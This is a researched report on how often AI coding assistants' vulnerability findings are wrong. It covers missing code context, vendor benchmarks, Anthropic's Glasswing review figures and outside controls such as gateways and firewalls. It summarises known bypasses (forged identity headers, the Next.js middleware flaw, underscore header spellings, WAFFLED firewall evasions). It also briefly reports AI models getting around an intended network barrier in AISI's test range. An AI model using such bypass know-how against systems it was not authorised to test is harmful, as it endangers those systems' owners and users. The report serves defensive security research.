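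A guard is a condition that keeps dangerous code from running, and a sanitizer is code that makes a value harmless. Either can be in the reported function or somewhere else. An assistant has missed context if it overlooks a sanitizer in the next file, but it has misread code it already had if the sanitizer is three lines above the reported line.

Counted narrowly, missing context therefore accounts for the 20 errors in the second row, which are 19% of Claude Code's errors and 15% of all its warnings. Including overlooked safeguards raises the count to 39, or 38% of its errors and 30% of its warnings. For Codex, the narrow count is zero and the broader count is three. Neither count separates files the assistant never opened from files it opened but misunderstood, and more searching would help only with the unopened files.

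### How other code makes a warning false

One of Claude Code's errors involved `zs_create_pool`, a function in the Linux kernel's memory-management code. It calls another function, `create_cache`, to allocate memory. This simplified version shows how they fit together:

```c
create_cache(pool) {
    pool->handle_cachep = allocate();
    pool->second_cache = allocate();
    if (pool->second_cache == NULL)
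        return ERROR;          /* handle_cachep is still allocated */
    return OK;
}

zs_create_pool() {
    ...
    if (create_cache(pool) == ERROR)
        goto failed;
    ...
failed:
    zs_destroy_pool(pool);     /* releases handle_cachep */
}
```

Claude Code saw that `create_cache` can return early without releasing `handle_cachep`, and wrongly reported a memory leak, a flaw in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs. `create_cache` stores the allocated memory in `pool`, which is controlled by its caller, `zs_create_pool`. When `create_cache` fails, `zs_create_pool` jumps to its error-handling code and calls `zs_destroy_pool`, which calls another function to release the memory. To avoid the error, Claude Code needed to trace the failure back to the caller and then into the cleanup code. It also needed to check for other callers, because the leak would be real if any of them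 skipped the cleanup.

A single fact about a project can invalidate thousands of warnings. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in gpac, an open-source multimedia project. A null pointer refers to no valid object in memory, and a program that tries to use one usually crashes. The rule flags code that uses a returned pointer without first checking that it is not null. In gpac, the relevant functions never return null as long as callers follow the project's conventions, so its programmers leave out the check. This practice accounted for 4,827 of the warnings, about three quarters.

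Someone who knew the convention could have dismissed all 4,827 at once. Claude Code reported only 15 null-pointer problems in gpac, of which 4 were wrong, and Codex reported 4, all correct. The two assistants may have inferred the convention, or they may have examined fewer places.

Missing context can also hide a real vulnerability. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to find vulnerabilities, describes a Linux driver that calls `devm_kasprintf` and uses the result without checking for null. `devm_kasprintf` calls another function, which returns null when memory runs out, so the missing check is a real flaw. Models that saw only the driver's own function, such as the small Qwen3-4B, consistently judged it safe. The suspicious line looks much like the one in gpac, and only the called function's code shows whether the flaw is real.

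### How reliable are these counts?

Codex judged 6,442 sampled warnings, including its own, and people checked 621 of those judgements and found 94% accurate. Li and colleagues say that people checked up to five correct and five incorrect warnings for each tool on each project. Codex never had more than five of either kind on one project, so under that rule people reviewed all 44 of its own warnings, as well as most of Claude Code's. This reduces the concern about Codex judging its own warnings, though reviewers who see a machine's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

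The causes are less certain. Two of the researchers examined 355 reports by hand to create the categories, and Codex then used them to classify all 5,896 false positives. People checked 425 of its classifications and found 88% correct. Most of the mistakes involved reports with several contributing causes, where Codex did not consistently apply the rules for choosing the primary one.

Those rules can undercount errors caused by missing context. The researchers put each error in the first category that fit. They checked first for harmless code treated as relevant to a vulnerability, then for incomplete or impossible paths through the program, then for misunderstood code, and finally for failure to follow the prompt. If an assistant assumed that a harmless function runs system commands because it never read the function's definition, the error would go in the first category, even though reading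 one more file would have prevented it. Some of the 43 Claude Code errors in that category may have started this way, but the published counts don't show how many.

The study's overall percentages are even weaker evidence about coding assistants. Across all the tools, 63% of errors came from treating harmless code as relevant and 15% from not following data across functions and files. But a single configuration of IRIS, a specialised tool that combines a language model with CodeQL, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 errors in the larger category. For example, IRIS mistakenly treated `Map.put()`, an ordinary Java operation that stores a value, as dangerous.

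The list of error causes has no category for gateways, network rules or other deployment controls. Codex could suggest new causes, but the researchers concluded after their review that they needed none. A warning about a real flaw behind a protective gateway would have counted as correct and been left out of the error analysis, so the missing category doesn't show that outside controls rarely matter.

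In *VulnAgent-R2* (2026), a paper about a detection system with several AI agents, two annotators classified 260 errors. They attributed 24% to missing assumptions about how the program is built or run, which could include deployment, and 22% to the unstated behaviour of helper functions. Build settings are often in the repository, so the 24% is not an estimate of how often outside controls invalidate findings.

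Li and colleagues also ran each AI configuration only once, and repeated runs can differ considerably. In tests for *Antaeus* (2026), a system for finding flaws in program logic, coding agents running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 recovered a confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of repeated runs on average. The agents chose which of each repository's functions to inspect and skipped the rest. A second run of Codex on the 24 projects might have produced warnings noticeably different from the original 44.

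### Why one function often cannot settle the question

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 81 papers on AI vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals and found that 88% asked a model to judge whether a single function is vulnerable. To find out whether this can be determined from the function alone, two security researchers on the team examined 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable.

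They concluded that only 151 of the functions were really the source of a vulnerability, and that confirming any of the 151 requires information from outside the function. The team also examined 90 functions that the datasets label as secure, and could imagine surrounding code that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

One of their examples is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. It divides an amount of data by `num_splits`, the number of parts the caller wants, without checking for zero, which would make it crash. The crash can't happen if every caller checks for zero first, but you can't tell from the function alone whether they do. The invoice handler has the same problem, because its safety depends on what earlier code does to the request.

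The figure of 151 out of 151 reflects a strict standard, because Risse and colleagues asked whether the function proves that a vulnerability exists. An experienced reviewer could often make a good guess without that proof. The two researchers agreed on 98% of their judgements about context, so the result doesn't depend on one person's reading.

In most cases the missing information was in the program. Across the datasets, 43% to 52% of the vulnerabilities depended on another function, and 40% to 47% on the values that callers passed in. Only 2 of the 151 depended on the program's environment, such as whether a certain file existed. That share could be very different for web applications behind gateways, because the datasets consist mainly of C code and come from flaws that developers fixed by changing the program.

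Even the fix for a vulnerability can look irrelevant to security. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in the MariaDB database. The function `const_item()` always reported that an expression was constant, and the developers changed it to check whether the expression used any tables. Another part of the database relies on that answer when it rearranges queries, and a wrong answer produces an invalid plan and crashes the program.

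However, models also make mistakes when the code they are shown includes the relevant change. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on 1,000 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its fixed version. Claude Opus 4.8 called both versions vulnerable in 53% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82%. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both versions correctly in 18% of pairs and GPT-5.2 in 11%, while random guessing would achieve 25%.

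Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge without the surrounding code, as Risse and colleagues would predict, but that is probably not the whole explanation. For six smaller models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a function. Among pairs of similar length, the classifier ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one 78% of the time, although the models' own answers were at or slightly above chance. The function text therefore contained useful information that the models did not turn into correct answers. Access to more files would not fix errors that occur because an assistant misses a check in code it has already processed.

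### Finding the code and using it

*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the surrounding code helps AI assistants recognise vulnerabilities, and whether they find that code. It uses 111 code changes that introduced real vulnerabilities, and marks the parts of each repository that a reader would need to recognise the flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27% of attempts when given only the change, and in 75% when also given the marked code. The improvement may be somewhat inflated because GPT-5.5 had helped propose which code to mark, though a person reviewed every passage.

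The team then let seven models explore the repositories themselves. All of them opened most of the marked code but cited much less of it in their final reports. GPT-5.5 cited the largest share, 36%, after viewing 73%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86% and cited only 13%. The models were better at citing the lines that introduced a vulnerability than the supporting code, such as the path an attacker could take to reach those lines or a definition the lines depended on.

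A model may use code that it doesn't cite, so the gap does not measure how much code the models ignored. Because every change in the benchmark was a real vulnerability, the results also contain no false positives. They do show that failure to open the file is often the wrong diagnosis. Reviewers also can't easily check a report's claim that an attacker can reach the code if the report omits the code that determines whether this is true.

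Adding more code to the prompt does not always help. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two older models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, with added context: the functions that call the target function, the functions it calls, and the shared variables it uses. Accuracy fell slightly in all six comparisons. On one dataset, UniXcoder's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. These models could read only about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far fewer than a current assistant can. The researchers' own method reached 67.8% on the same dataset by selecting the most relevant context and training a language model to reason about it.

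### Semgrep's tests of web applications

Early results for coding assistants on web applications were poor. Semgrep researchers reviewed 445 findings in 11 large open-source Python applications (*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, 2025). Claude Code was right in 14% of its findings and Codex in 18%. The models, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now obsolete, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

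The errors still illustrate the problem of missed code. Only 2 of Claude Code's 38 SQL injection reports were correct. Semgrep's researchers found that the models had trouble following data through several layers of an application and sometimes failed to recognise server code that made input safe. Claude Code often recommended protecting database queries that were already safe.

The prompt probably led to more false findings. It told the assistant that someone had already reported "several" vulnerabilities of a given type and asked it to find them all. An assistant that believed this would have had a reason to keep reporting problems in an application that had none.

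Newer models did much better in *3.5x more true positives*, a benchmark that Semgrep published in June 2026. Semgrep sells one of the products compared, and its own researchers decided which vulnerabilities were real. Precision is the share of findings that are correct, and recall is the share of known vulnerabilities that the system finds.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% |
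| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's product, with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% |
| Semgrep's product with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% |

About 30% to 36% of findings were therefore wrong, compared with more than 80% in 2025. The prompt may have contributed to the drop, along with better models. Semgrep had tuned the 2026 prompt to perform as well as possible, and it included instructions on what to look for, what to skip and how to investigate.

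Semgrep's product first uses conventional program analysis to list places worth examining, then gives them to the model one at a time. Showing the model more of the repository in this way more than tripled its recall but hardly changed the share of its findings that were wrong. Semgrep doesn't break down the remaining errors by cause, so the benchmark cannot show how many came from missed code.

### AWS's test with deceptively safe code

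Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a much harsher test in September 2026. AWS also sells security services, so this too is a vendor's measurement. *The state of AI for security* describes the test, called the Deception Benchmark, which scores models on 9,695 code samples. About half are vulnerable, and half are safe but look suspicious. Each model had to decide in a single pass, without tools, whether a sample was vulnerable. AWS tried a direct prompt and one that asked for a proof of exploit.

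| Model | Direct: safe code flagged | Direct: vulnerabilities missed | Proof: safe code flagged | Proof: vulnerabilities missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

Asking for a proof reduced false alarms for all 12 models tested, but it also made each model miss more real vulnerabilities. No model kept both its false alarm rate and its miss rate below 10%.

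These rates are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues or Semgrep. AWS reports the false positive rate, the share of safe samples that a model flags. The false discovery rate, the share of findings that are wrong, also depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If *v* is the share of samples that are vulnerable, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the share of vulnerabilities missed, then:

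false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *v*) / [*f*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *m*)*v*]

With the proof prompt, Claude Opus 5 has *f* = 0.249 and *m* = 0.168. When half the samples are vulnerable, as in the benchmark, about 23% of its findings are wrong. If only one in 20 were vulnerable and the model made errors at the same rates, about 85% of its findings would be wrong.

The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on ordinary code, because AWS generated the samples with AI, tested them on leading models and discarded those that were easy for the models. An assistant that can search a repository and run tests may do better. GPT-5.4 flagged 81% of the safe samples under AWS's direct prompt, but only 9 of 44 warnings were wrong when Codex used the same model. AWS cautions that extra steps may not help a model that cannot tell an effective protection from an ineffective one.

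For 2,707 of the scored samples, whether the code is exploitable depends on the deployment. For instance, the code may allow server-side request forgery while a Kubernetes network policy blocks the attack. The models flagged the code and ignored the network policy, even though it was right next to the code. AWS reports that models did worse on these samples than on the others, but its announcement gives no separate error rate.

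## How often do facts outside the repository overturn a finding?

The main published figures on AI-found vulnerabilities don't measure how often a gateway, network rule, login layer or deployment setting makes a finding wrong. Semgrep's Host header case is one example, but a single case can't establish a rate. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) measures how the severity of known vulnerabilities changes with where the software runs and other factors, but these were not AI findings. Several other counts from 2026 measure how many AI findings survive human review, but the reviewers judged open-source code that wasn't behind any particular company's gateway or network.

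### Known vulnerabilities in deployed software

Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and its report draws on tens of thousands of applications. In one analysis, the company took known vulnerabilities in third-party libraries that were initially scored as critical and adjusted their severity for context. Only 18% remained critical, the same share as a year earlier.

The scores follow CVSS, a standard that rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and calls those at 9.0 or above critical. Datadog recalculates the scores using four facts, only two of which concern the deployment, so its method doesn't support the conclusion that deployment makes the other 82% harmless.

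The table applies Datadog's rules and the CVSS 3.1 formula to a vulnerability with a base score of 9.8. An attacker can exploit it over a network without logging in, and can read, change or disable everything the software handles. A public exploit exists in every row, and each row after the first adds one more fact.

| Fact | Datadog's adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A public exploit exists | Rates the exploit as a proof of concept | 9.3 |
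| The internet can't reach the service | Treats the attack as local | 7.9 |
| The service doesn't run in production | Treats the damage as low | 6.9 |
| The estimated chance of exploitation is below 1% | Treats the attack as complex | 7.7 |

The estimate in the last row comes from EPSS, a public system that predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each known vulnerability. The estimate is the same for every service that contains the vulnerability. A low estimate is enough to take this vulnerability out of the critical range, even if the service runs in production and anyone on the internet can reach it.

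Among .NET libraries, 98% of critical vulnerabilities lost that rating, compared with 51% among PHP libraries. Datadog says low average EPSS scores probably explain the .NET figure. It doesn't report the effect of each rule separately, so 82% is only an upper limit on the share downgraded because of deployment facts.

Even the two deployment rules don't show that an attack would fail. If the internet can't reach a service, an employee or an attacker who has already broken into the network may still be able to. It is also unclear which facts Datadog used. Its main text and method section both list production status, but the main text adds whether the service is under active attack, while the method section adds internet exposure.

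Datadog reports that 87% of organisations have at least one "exploitable" vulnerability, but it uses the word differently from this reference. It identified these vulnerabilities from public catalogues of exploits and known attacks, and did not test whether each organisation's own controls would stop an attacker.

### Dismissed alerts

A company's records of dismissed security alerts could come closer to an answer, because its own engineers can find out what protects the code, but they would have to record the reason for each dismissal in enough detail. One developer might close the invoice finding as "won't fix" because the gateway replaces the header, and another might do so because the team has no time. A count of "won't fix" alerts would combine the two. The team in Anthropic's guide with the 40% false positive rate had to investigate to learn why its developers had dismissed reproducible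 findings.

In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, advises companies with thousands of old alerts to validate them and remove duplicates first. Oliveira then suggests ranking the rest by evidence of exploitation, business importance and whether an attacker can reach the code in the deployed application. A company that did this and recorded which control blocked each attack would have much of the missing data. But Oliveira offers the advice as a way to set priorities and gives no figures on how many alerts are unreachable.

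### Anthropic's review figures

Anthropic has used Claude Mythos Preview and its other Claude models to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. It also gives companies access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Outside security firms have reviewed some of the open-source findings, and the results look impressive.

| Date (2026) | Findings reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
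| April | 198 | Reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% |
| 22 May | 1,900, all severities | 1,726 valid (90.8%) |
| 22 May | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | 1,587 valid (90.6%), of which 1,094 were still high or critical |
| 2 November | 6,376, all severities | 6,009 valid (94.2%) |

The April figure measures agreement about severity, not how often the model was right that a vulnerability existed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* quotes Anthropic as saying that its contractors reviewed the 198 reports by hand. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls the figure incomplete because it doesn't show how many times Mythos flagged safe code.

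The May figures fill part of that gap. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the result for all severities, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives it for findings that the model rated high or critical. About 9% of the second group were not valid, and reviewers rated 493 of the valid findings, or 31%, below high. Exact agreement on severity in this group therefore can't have exceeded 69% of valid findings, well below the 89% from April. This doesn't prove that the model got worse, because the two samples may have contained different mixes of findings, but the 89% probably overstated agreement on the findings it rated most severe.

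None of this reveals much about outside controls. The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is a real bug and assess its severity. They work on the open-source program itself, so they have no reason to examine the gateway or firewall of a company that uses it.

The true positive rate also depends on what counts as "valid". Anthropic (2026) explains on its dashboard that its rate includes "won't fix" findings. These are real bugs that the maintainer (a person who looks after an open-source project) is unlikely to address, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that isn't typically reachable. Anthropic includes them because it relies on the security firms for this count and learns what a maintainer thinks only after sending the report. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model understands code, but it counts a flaw as a success even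 when attackers can't normally reach the code, much like the flaw in the invoice handler behind its gateway.

The reviewed findings may not represent the rest either. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and the firms had reviewed about 17% of them. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for reporting, so the remaining 31,590 could have a higher or lower error rate.

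Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has questioned the 94.2% for another reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) confirms that the true positive rate includes duplicates. Counting duplicates exaggerates the number of separate vulnerabilities more clearly than the model's accuracy, because a duplicate can still be right about the code. The withdrawals are hard to interpret because Anthropic may withdraw an entry when it retracts the finding, when the bug was already known, or when it replaces the entry with an edited one.

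Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported vulnerabilities by 2 November. A patch shows that a maintainer thought the code worth changing, but maintainers often fix flaws that many installations already block. The patch count can also miss real flaws that projects fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* identifies 18 such findings.

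### Why open-source results transfer poorly

A library like curl, which developers build into many different applications to transfer data, has no single deployment. When curl's maintainers receive a report, they ask whether the attack breaks a guarantee that applies to every curl user. They can't judge the report by whether a gateway blocks the attack, because users have different gateways or none.

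AI coding assistants need a written threat model to judge whether a finding is valid. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) argued that a maintainer's documented security boundary is an objective fact about how that person maintains the software. If the maintainer states that the software is designed to let anyone who can edit the configuration file run code, that behaviour isn't a vulnerability in the project. People who need stronger protection can try to change the maintainer's mind or use different software.

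The article *Not a security issue* (2026) describes how several AI scanners applied such a policy when run on curl. Curl's disclosure policy lists sixteen kinds of bug that the project doesn't treat as security issues. One scanner found that curl processes the parts of a web form recursively, with no limit on depth, and built a 150,000-line configuration file that crashed the program. It filed this as an ordinary bug because the attack works only if the user runs curl with a configuration or command line that the attacker supplies.

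A security firm that reproduced the crash could reasonably mark the finding as valid, while curl's maintainers would say it isn't a vulnerability. Both would have the facts right, and neither judgment would depend on a gateway or any other control in a real installation.

Some threat models assume that outside controls exist. According to *Not a security issue*, curl excludes transfers that never end, because applications already need a way to handle stalled connections. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, excludes denial-of-service attacks (attempts to make a service unavailable) that routine process restarts can mitigate. It is reasonable to expect people who deploy the software to have these controls, but not all of them do. An application that uses curl without a time limit could hang forever, even though curl's maintainers were right to reject the report.

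A company that relied on open-source verdicts could therefore ignore a rejected report about a problem that its own application doesn't handle, or rush to fix an accepted vulnerability that its network already blocks.

### Daniel Stenberg's figures for curl

In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described it as overwhelmed by "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), he said such reports had stopped and curl was receiving more and more good ones, almost all written with the help of AI.

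His figures from November are less encouraging. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he had received 45 findings from Anthropic through Project Glasswing and had analysed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low severity. At most 15 of the 34, or 44%, were therefore vulnerabilities.

That is less than half of Anthropic's 94.2%, but Anthropic's reviewers judge whether the bug is real, whereas Stenberg judges whether it is a vulnerability under curl's policy. The 19 may include real bugs that the policy excludes, as well as cases where the model misread the code. Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, and these should contain more errors. Curl is also a difficult target because many people and tools have already searched it for vulnerabilities.

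So Stenberg's 56% shows how much the standard for a "vulnerability" can affect a published success rate, but it doesn't estimate how often outside controls invalidate AI findings. Anthropic seems to accept the maintainer's authority here, since its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* states that the company generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity.

### The MDASH pilot

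In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft announced a more selective approach called Codename MDASH. It aims to give maintainers confirmed vulnerabilities with proposed fixes, as the title of GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) suggests.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, describes a pilot in which a Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned open-source projects and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, the pilot had produced 99 private reports about six projects. Maintainers had fixed 55 of the reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

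The account doesn't give the number of raw findings or the reasons the researchers discarded some. Many may have been duplicates, which made up more than a fifth of Anthropic's ledger. Others may have been misreadings, ordinary bugs or flaws that the researchers couldn't confirm in the time they had. The 99 reports alone therefore don't give a false positive rate for the pilot. Neither do the 44 reports without a fix, since maintainers may still have been working on them.

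A breakdown would probably still show little about outside controls, because companies build the six projects (AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty) into their own systems in many different ways. Many people use Caddy, a web server, as a gateway, so in some systems it is the control that protects other code.

### GitHub's proof requirement

GitHub has also tightened the rules for people who report vulnerabilities in its own products. In May 2026, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown said that a complete submission must include a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact. Researchers must also validate AI-assisted findings before submitting them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes the proof-of-concept rule as a response to a large number of submissions that showed no real impact.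 Some had no proof of concept, and others described theoretical attacks that failed under scrutiny.

The rule appears to apply to GitHub's own bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and not to every project hosted on GitHub. This affects what a proof can establish, because a researcher demonstrating an attack on GitHub's live website has to get past any gateways, filters and login checks the company has put in front of its code. If one of them refuses a forged Host header, as Semgrep's infrastructure did, the researcher has no working attack to submit.

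CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warns that maintainers will give low priority to reports without a proof of concept. It also advises people to give their scanners the project's threat model. For an open-source project, the researcher usually runs the proof of concept on their own computer, so a successful one doesn't show that the attack would get past a company's gateway.

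A strict proof requirement can also hide the cases that a study would need to count. When a researcher tries an AI finding on a live website, sees it fail and gives up without submitting a report, the company has no record that a control invalidated the finding.

### A study that would measure the rate

Companies that scan their own code are in the best position to collect this data, because they can see both the code and the systems around it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own repositories. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic doesn't give the rate. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that traces vulnerabilities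 across repositories and uses separate AI agents to try to disprove each finding. If such a company also recorded why it rejected each finding, it could separate findings that misread the code from those that describe attacks an outside control blocks.

A proper study would judge the same findings at three stages:

1. Reviewers read only the repository and decide whether an attacker could carry out the attack.
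2. Different reviewers also read the gateway rules, network policies, login settings and other deployment configuration, and make the same decision.
3. Testers, with the company's permission, try the attack on the deployed system.

Before the first stage, someone has to write down exactly which attacker and what harm the finding describes. Otherwise, one reviewer may reject the invoice finding because strangers can't forge the header, while another accepts it because a different internal service can. The testers should then attack from that attacker's position, such as the public internet, a customer's account or another service on the internal network.

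Suppose an assistant reports 200 findings, and the first reviewers reject 60 because the code contains no weakness. The table below shows what might happen to the other 140. All these numbers are invented.

| Repository alone | With configuration | After the test | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Exploitable | Exploitable | 93 |
| Exploitable | Exploitable | Blocked | 15 |
| Exploitable | Blocked | Blocked | 26 |
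| Exploitable | Blocked | Exploitable | 6 |
| Total | | | 140 |

In this example, outside controls overturn 41 of the 140 findings, or 29%. Reviewers who read the configuration but ran no tests would have counted 32, or 23%. The totals are fairly close, but the configuration led to the wrong verdict on 21 findings. In 15 of them, a control that didn't appear in the files blocked the attack, perhaps a firewall rule that an engineer had added by hand. The other six are more dangerous because the files described a control that should have blocked the attack but didn't, so a company that relied on the files would have closed findings that an attacker could exploit.

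A failed attack doesn't prove that an outside control stopped it, because the first reviewers may have misread the code. The testers could check by repeating the attack on a copy of the system without the control. For the invoice handler, they would send the forged header once through the gateway and once directly to the handler. If only the direct request returns another user's invoices, the gateway stopped the attack. If both requests fail, the finding was wrong about the code and should be counted with the 60 that the first reviewers rejected.

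Some verdicts would also change just because a second person reviewed the finding. To measure this, the researchers could give a random sample of findings to new reviewers who see only the repository. If those reviewers reversed 5% of the verdicts without any new information, a similar rate of reversals at the second stage might have nothing to do with the configuration.

The study should also cover some code that the assistant judged safe. Deployment can make a flaw worse, as in OWASP's example of web applications that had to run with full rights to their database. A study of reported vulnerabilities alone can measure how often outside facts refute a finding, but it misses cases where those facts would have justified a new one.

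The precision of the estimate would depend more on the number of companies than on the number of findings. If the 140 findings were independent, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 22% and 37%. But a single gateway might invalidate 30 forged-header findings at one company, and none at another that has no gateway. The margin of error would then be much larger, and 20 findings from each of 50 companies would give a much better estimate than 1,000 from one.

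## When does an outside control fail, and should the covered code still be fixed?

An outside control invalidates a finding only if it meets four conditions:

1. It exists in production, not just in a design or a configuration file.
2. It lies on every path to the weak code.
3. It stops the particular attack that the finding describes.
4. It will stay in place for as long as the code depends on it.

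If the gateway in front of the invoice handler fails any of these four conditions, an attacker may be able to download other people's invoices. It is easy to overestimate the chance that all four hold. Someone who is 90% sure of each should be only about 66% sure of all four if the conditions are independent (0.9⁴). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a team that keeps its gateway rules up to date is also more likely to have closed the other routes.

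### A control that is missing from production

Suppose the platform team's repository contains a rule that deletes `X-User-Id` from incoming requests. The team may have deployed the rule only to a test gateway, or someone may have switched it off, so an assistant that reads the rule could mistakenly conclude that the invoice finding is wrong.

Even security specialists make such mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' capabilities, including how well they attack computer networks. In a two-week exercise, AISI had a range of models search for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, a copy for testing changes before they go live. Its staff found and fixed several real problems. The exercise doesn't show that the live platform had the same problems, but an assistant that assumed the staging copy was configured as AISI intended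 would have been wrong.

AISI made another such mistake in Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built for testing AI attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. AISI meant the models to have to take over an externally reachable machine before they could connect to the protected internal services. But a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and skip that step. Anyone who judged the internal services from the network plan would have overestimated their protection.

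### A path around the control

A company might add a second gateway for its mobile app that checks logins but forwards `X-User-Id` unchanged. Or the invoice handler might listen on an internal port that other containers can reach. In either case, the original gateway still works correctly for the requests that pass through it.

A flaw in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, let attackers skip a control without finding another route. Many Next.js applications use middleware, which is code that runs before the application produces a page, to check whether a user has logged in. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that Next.js marked its own internal requests with a special header and skipped the middleware when it saw that header, so that middleware would not trigger itself endlessly. The flaw, CVE-2025-29927, was that an outsider could send the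 header too. Like the invoice handler, Next.js mistakenly relied on a header that only a trusted component was supposed to set.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), an entry in a database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.1 out of 10. The flaw affected only applications that checked access in middleware. If a page also checked the user's permissions before returning any data, an attacker who skipped the middleware gained little.

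Middleware is usually in the application's own repository, so an assistant could have read it. Suppose the assistant had reported that a page lacked a login check, then withdrew the finding after seeing middleware that checked every request. It would have read the application correctly, but a flaw in the framework would still have left the page open to attack. Okta, which sells login services, recommends in *Next.js CVE-2025-29927* that customers look for access decisions made only in middleware. Vercel, which maintains Next.js, also advises against using middleware as the only protection for a route.

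### A control that stops a different attack

A gateway that deletes the `X-User-Id` header can still let through a variant spelling that the application treats as the same header. OAuth2 Proxy, an open-source program that checks logins in front of other applications, had this flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-64484* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the proxy removed certain identity and routing headers spelled with dashes but missed the same names with underscores. Many Python and PHP applications treat the two spellings as equivalent, so a logged-in user could send the underscore version through the proxy and possibly gain extra privileges.

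The proxy's login check still worked, so testing whether strangers could get in would not have revealed the flaw. Version 7.13.0 fixed it in November 2025, and OSV lists every earlier version back to 1.0 as affected. The programs behind the proxy may have appeared safe for years. The flaw was exploitable only if the application treated the two spellings as the same, so an engineer who examined the proxy or the application alone could easily have missed it.

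Web application firewalls can also interpret a request differently from the application behind them. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences between five firewalls and seven web frameworks. It started with simple attacks that all five firewalls blocked, then kept the attack text the same and varied the formatting around it, such as the markers that separate the parts of a form. A variation counted as a bypass if the firewall let the request through and the framework still recovered the attack text.

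After removing redundant variations, the researchers had 1,207 bypasses:

| Request format | Unique bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON | 557 |
| Multipart forms, often used for file uploads | 351 |
| XML | 299 |
| Total | 1,207 |

The total overstates the number of distinct tricks because the researchers counted bypasses separately for each pair of firewall and framework. In the abstract, they report bypasses of all five firewalls, but their results include none against AWS's. They used default settings, and their test applications only parsed and recorded requests. A bypass therefore means that the attack text reached the application, where it could do harm only if the code had a matching weakness.

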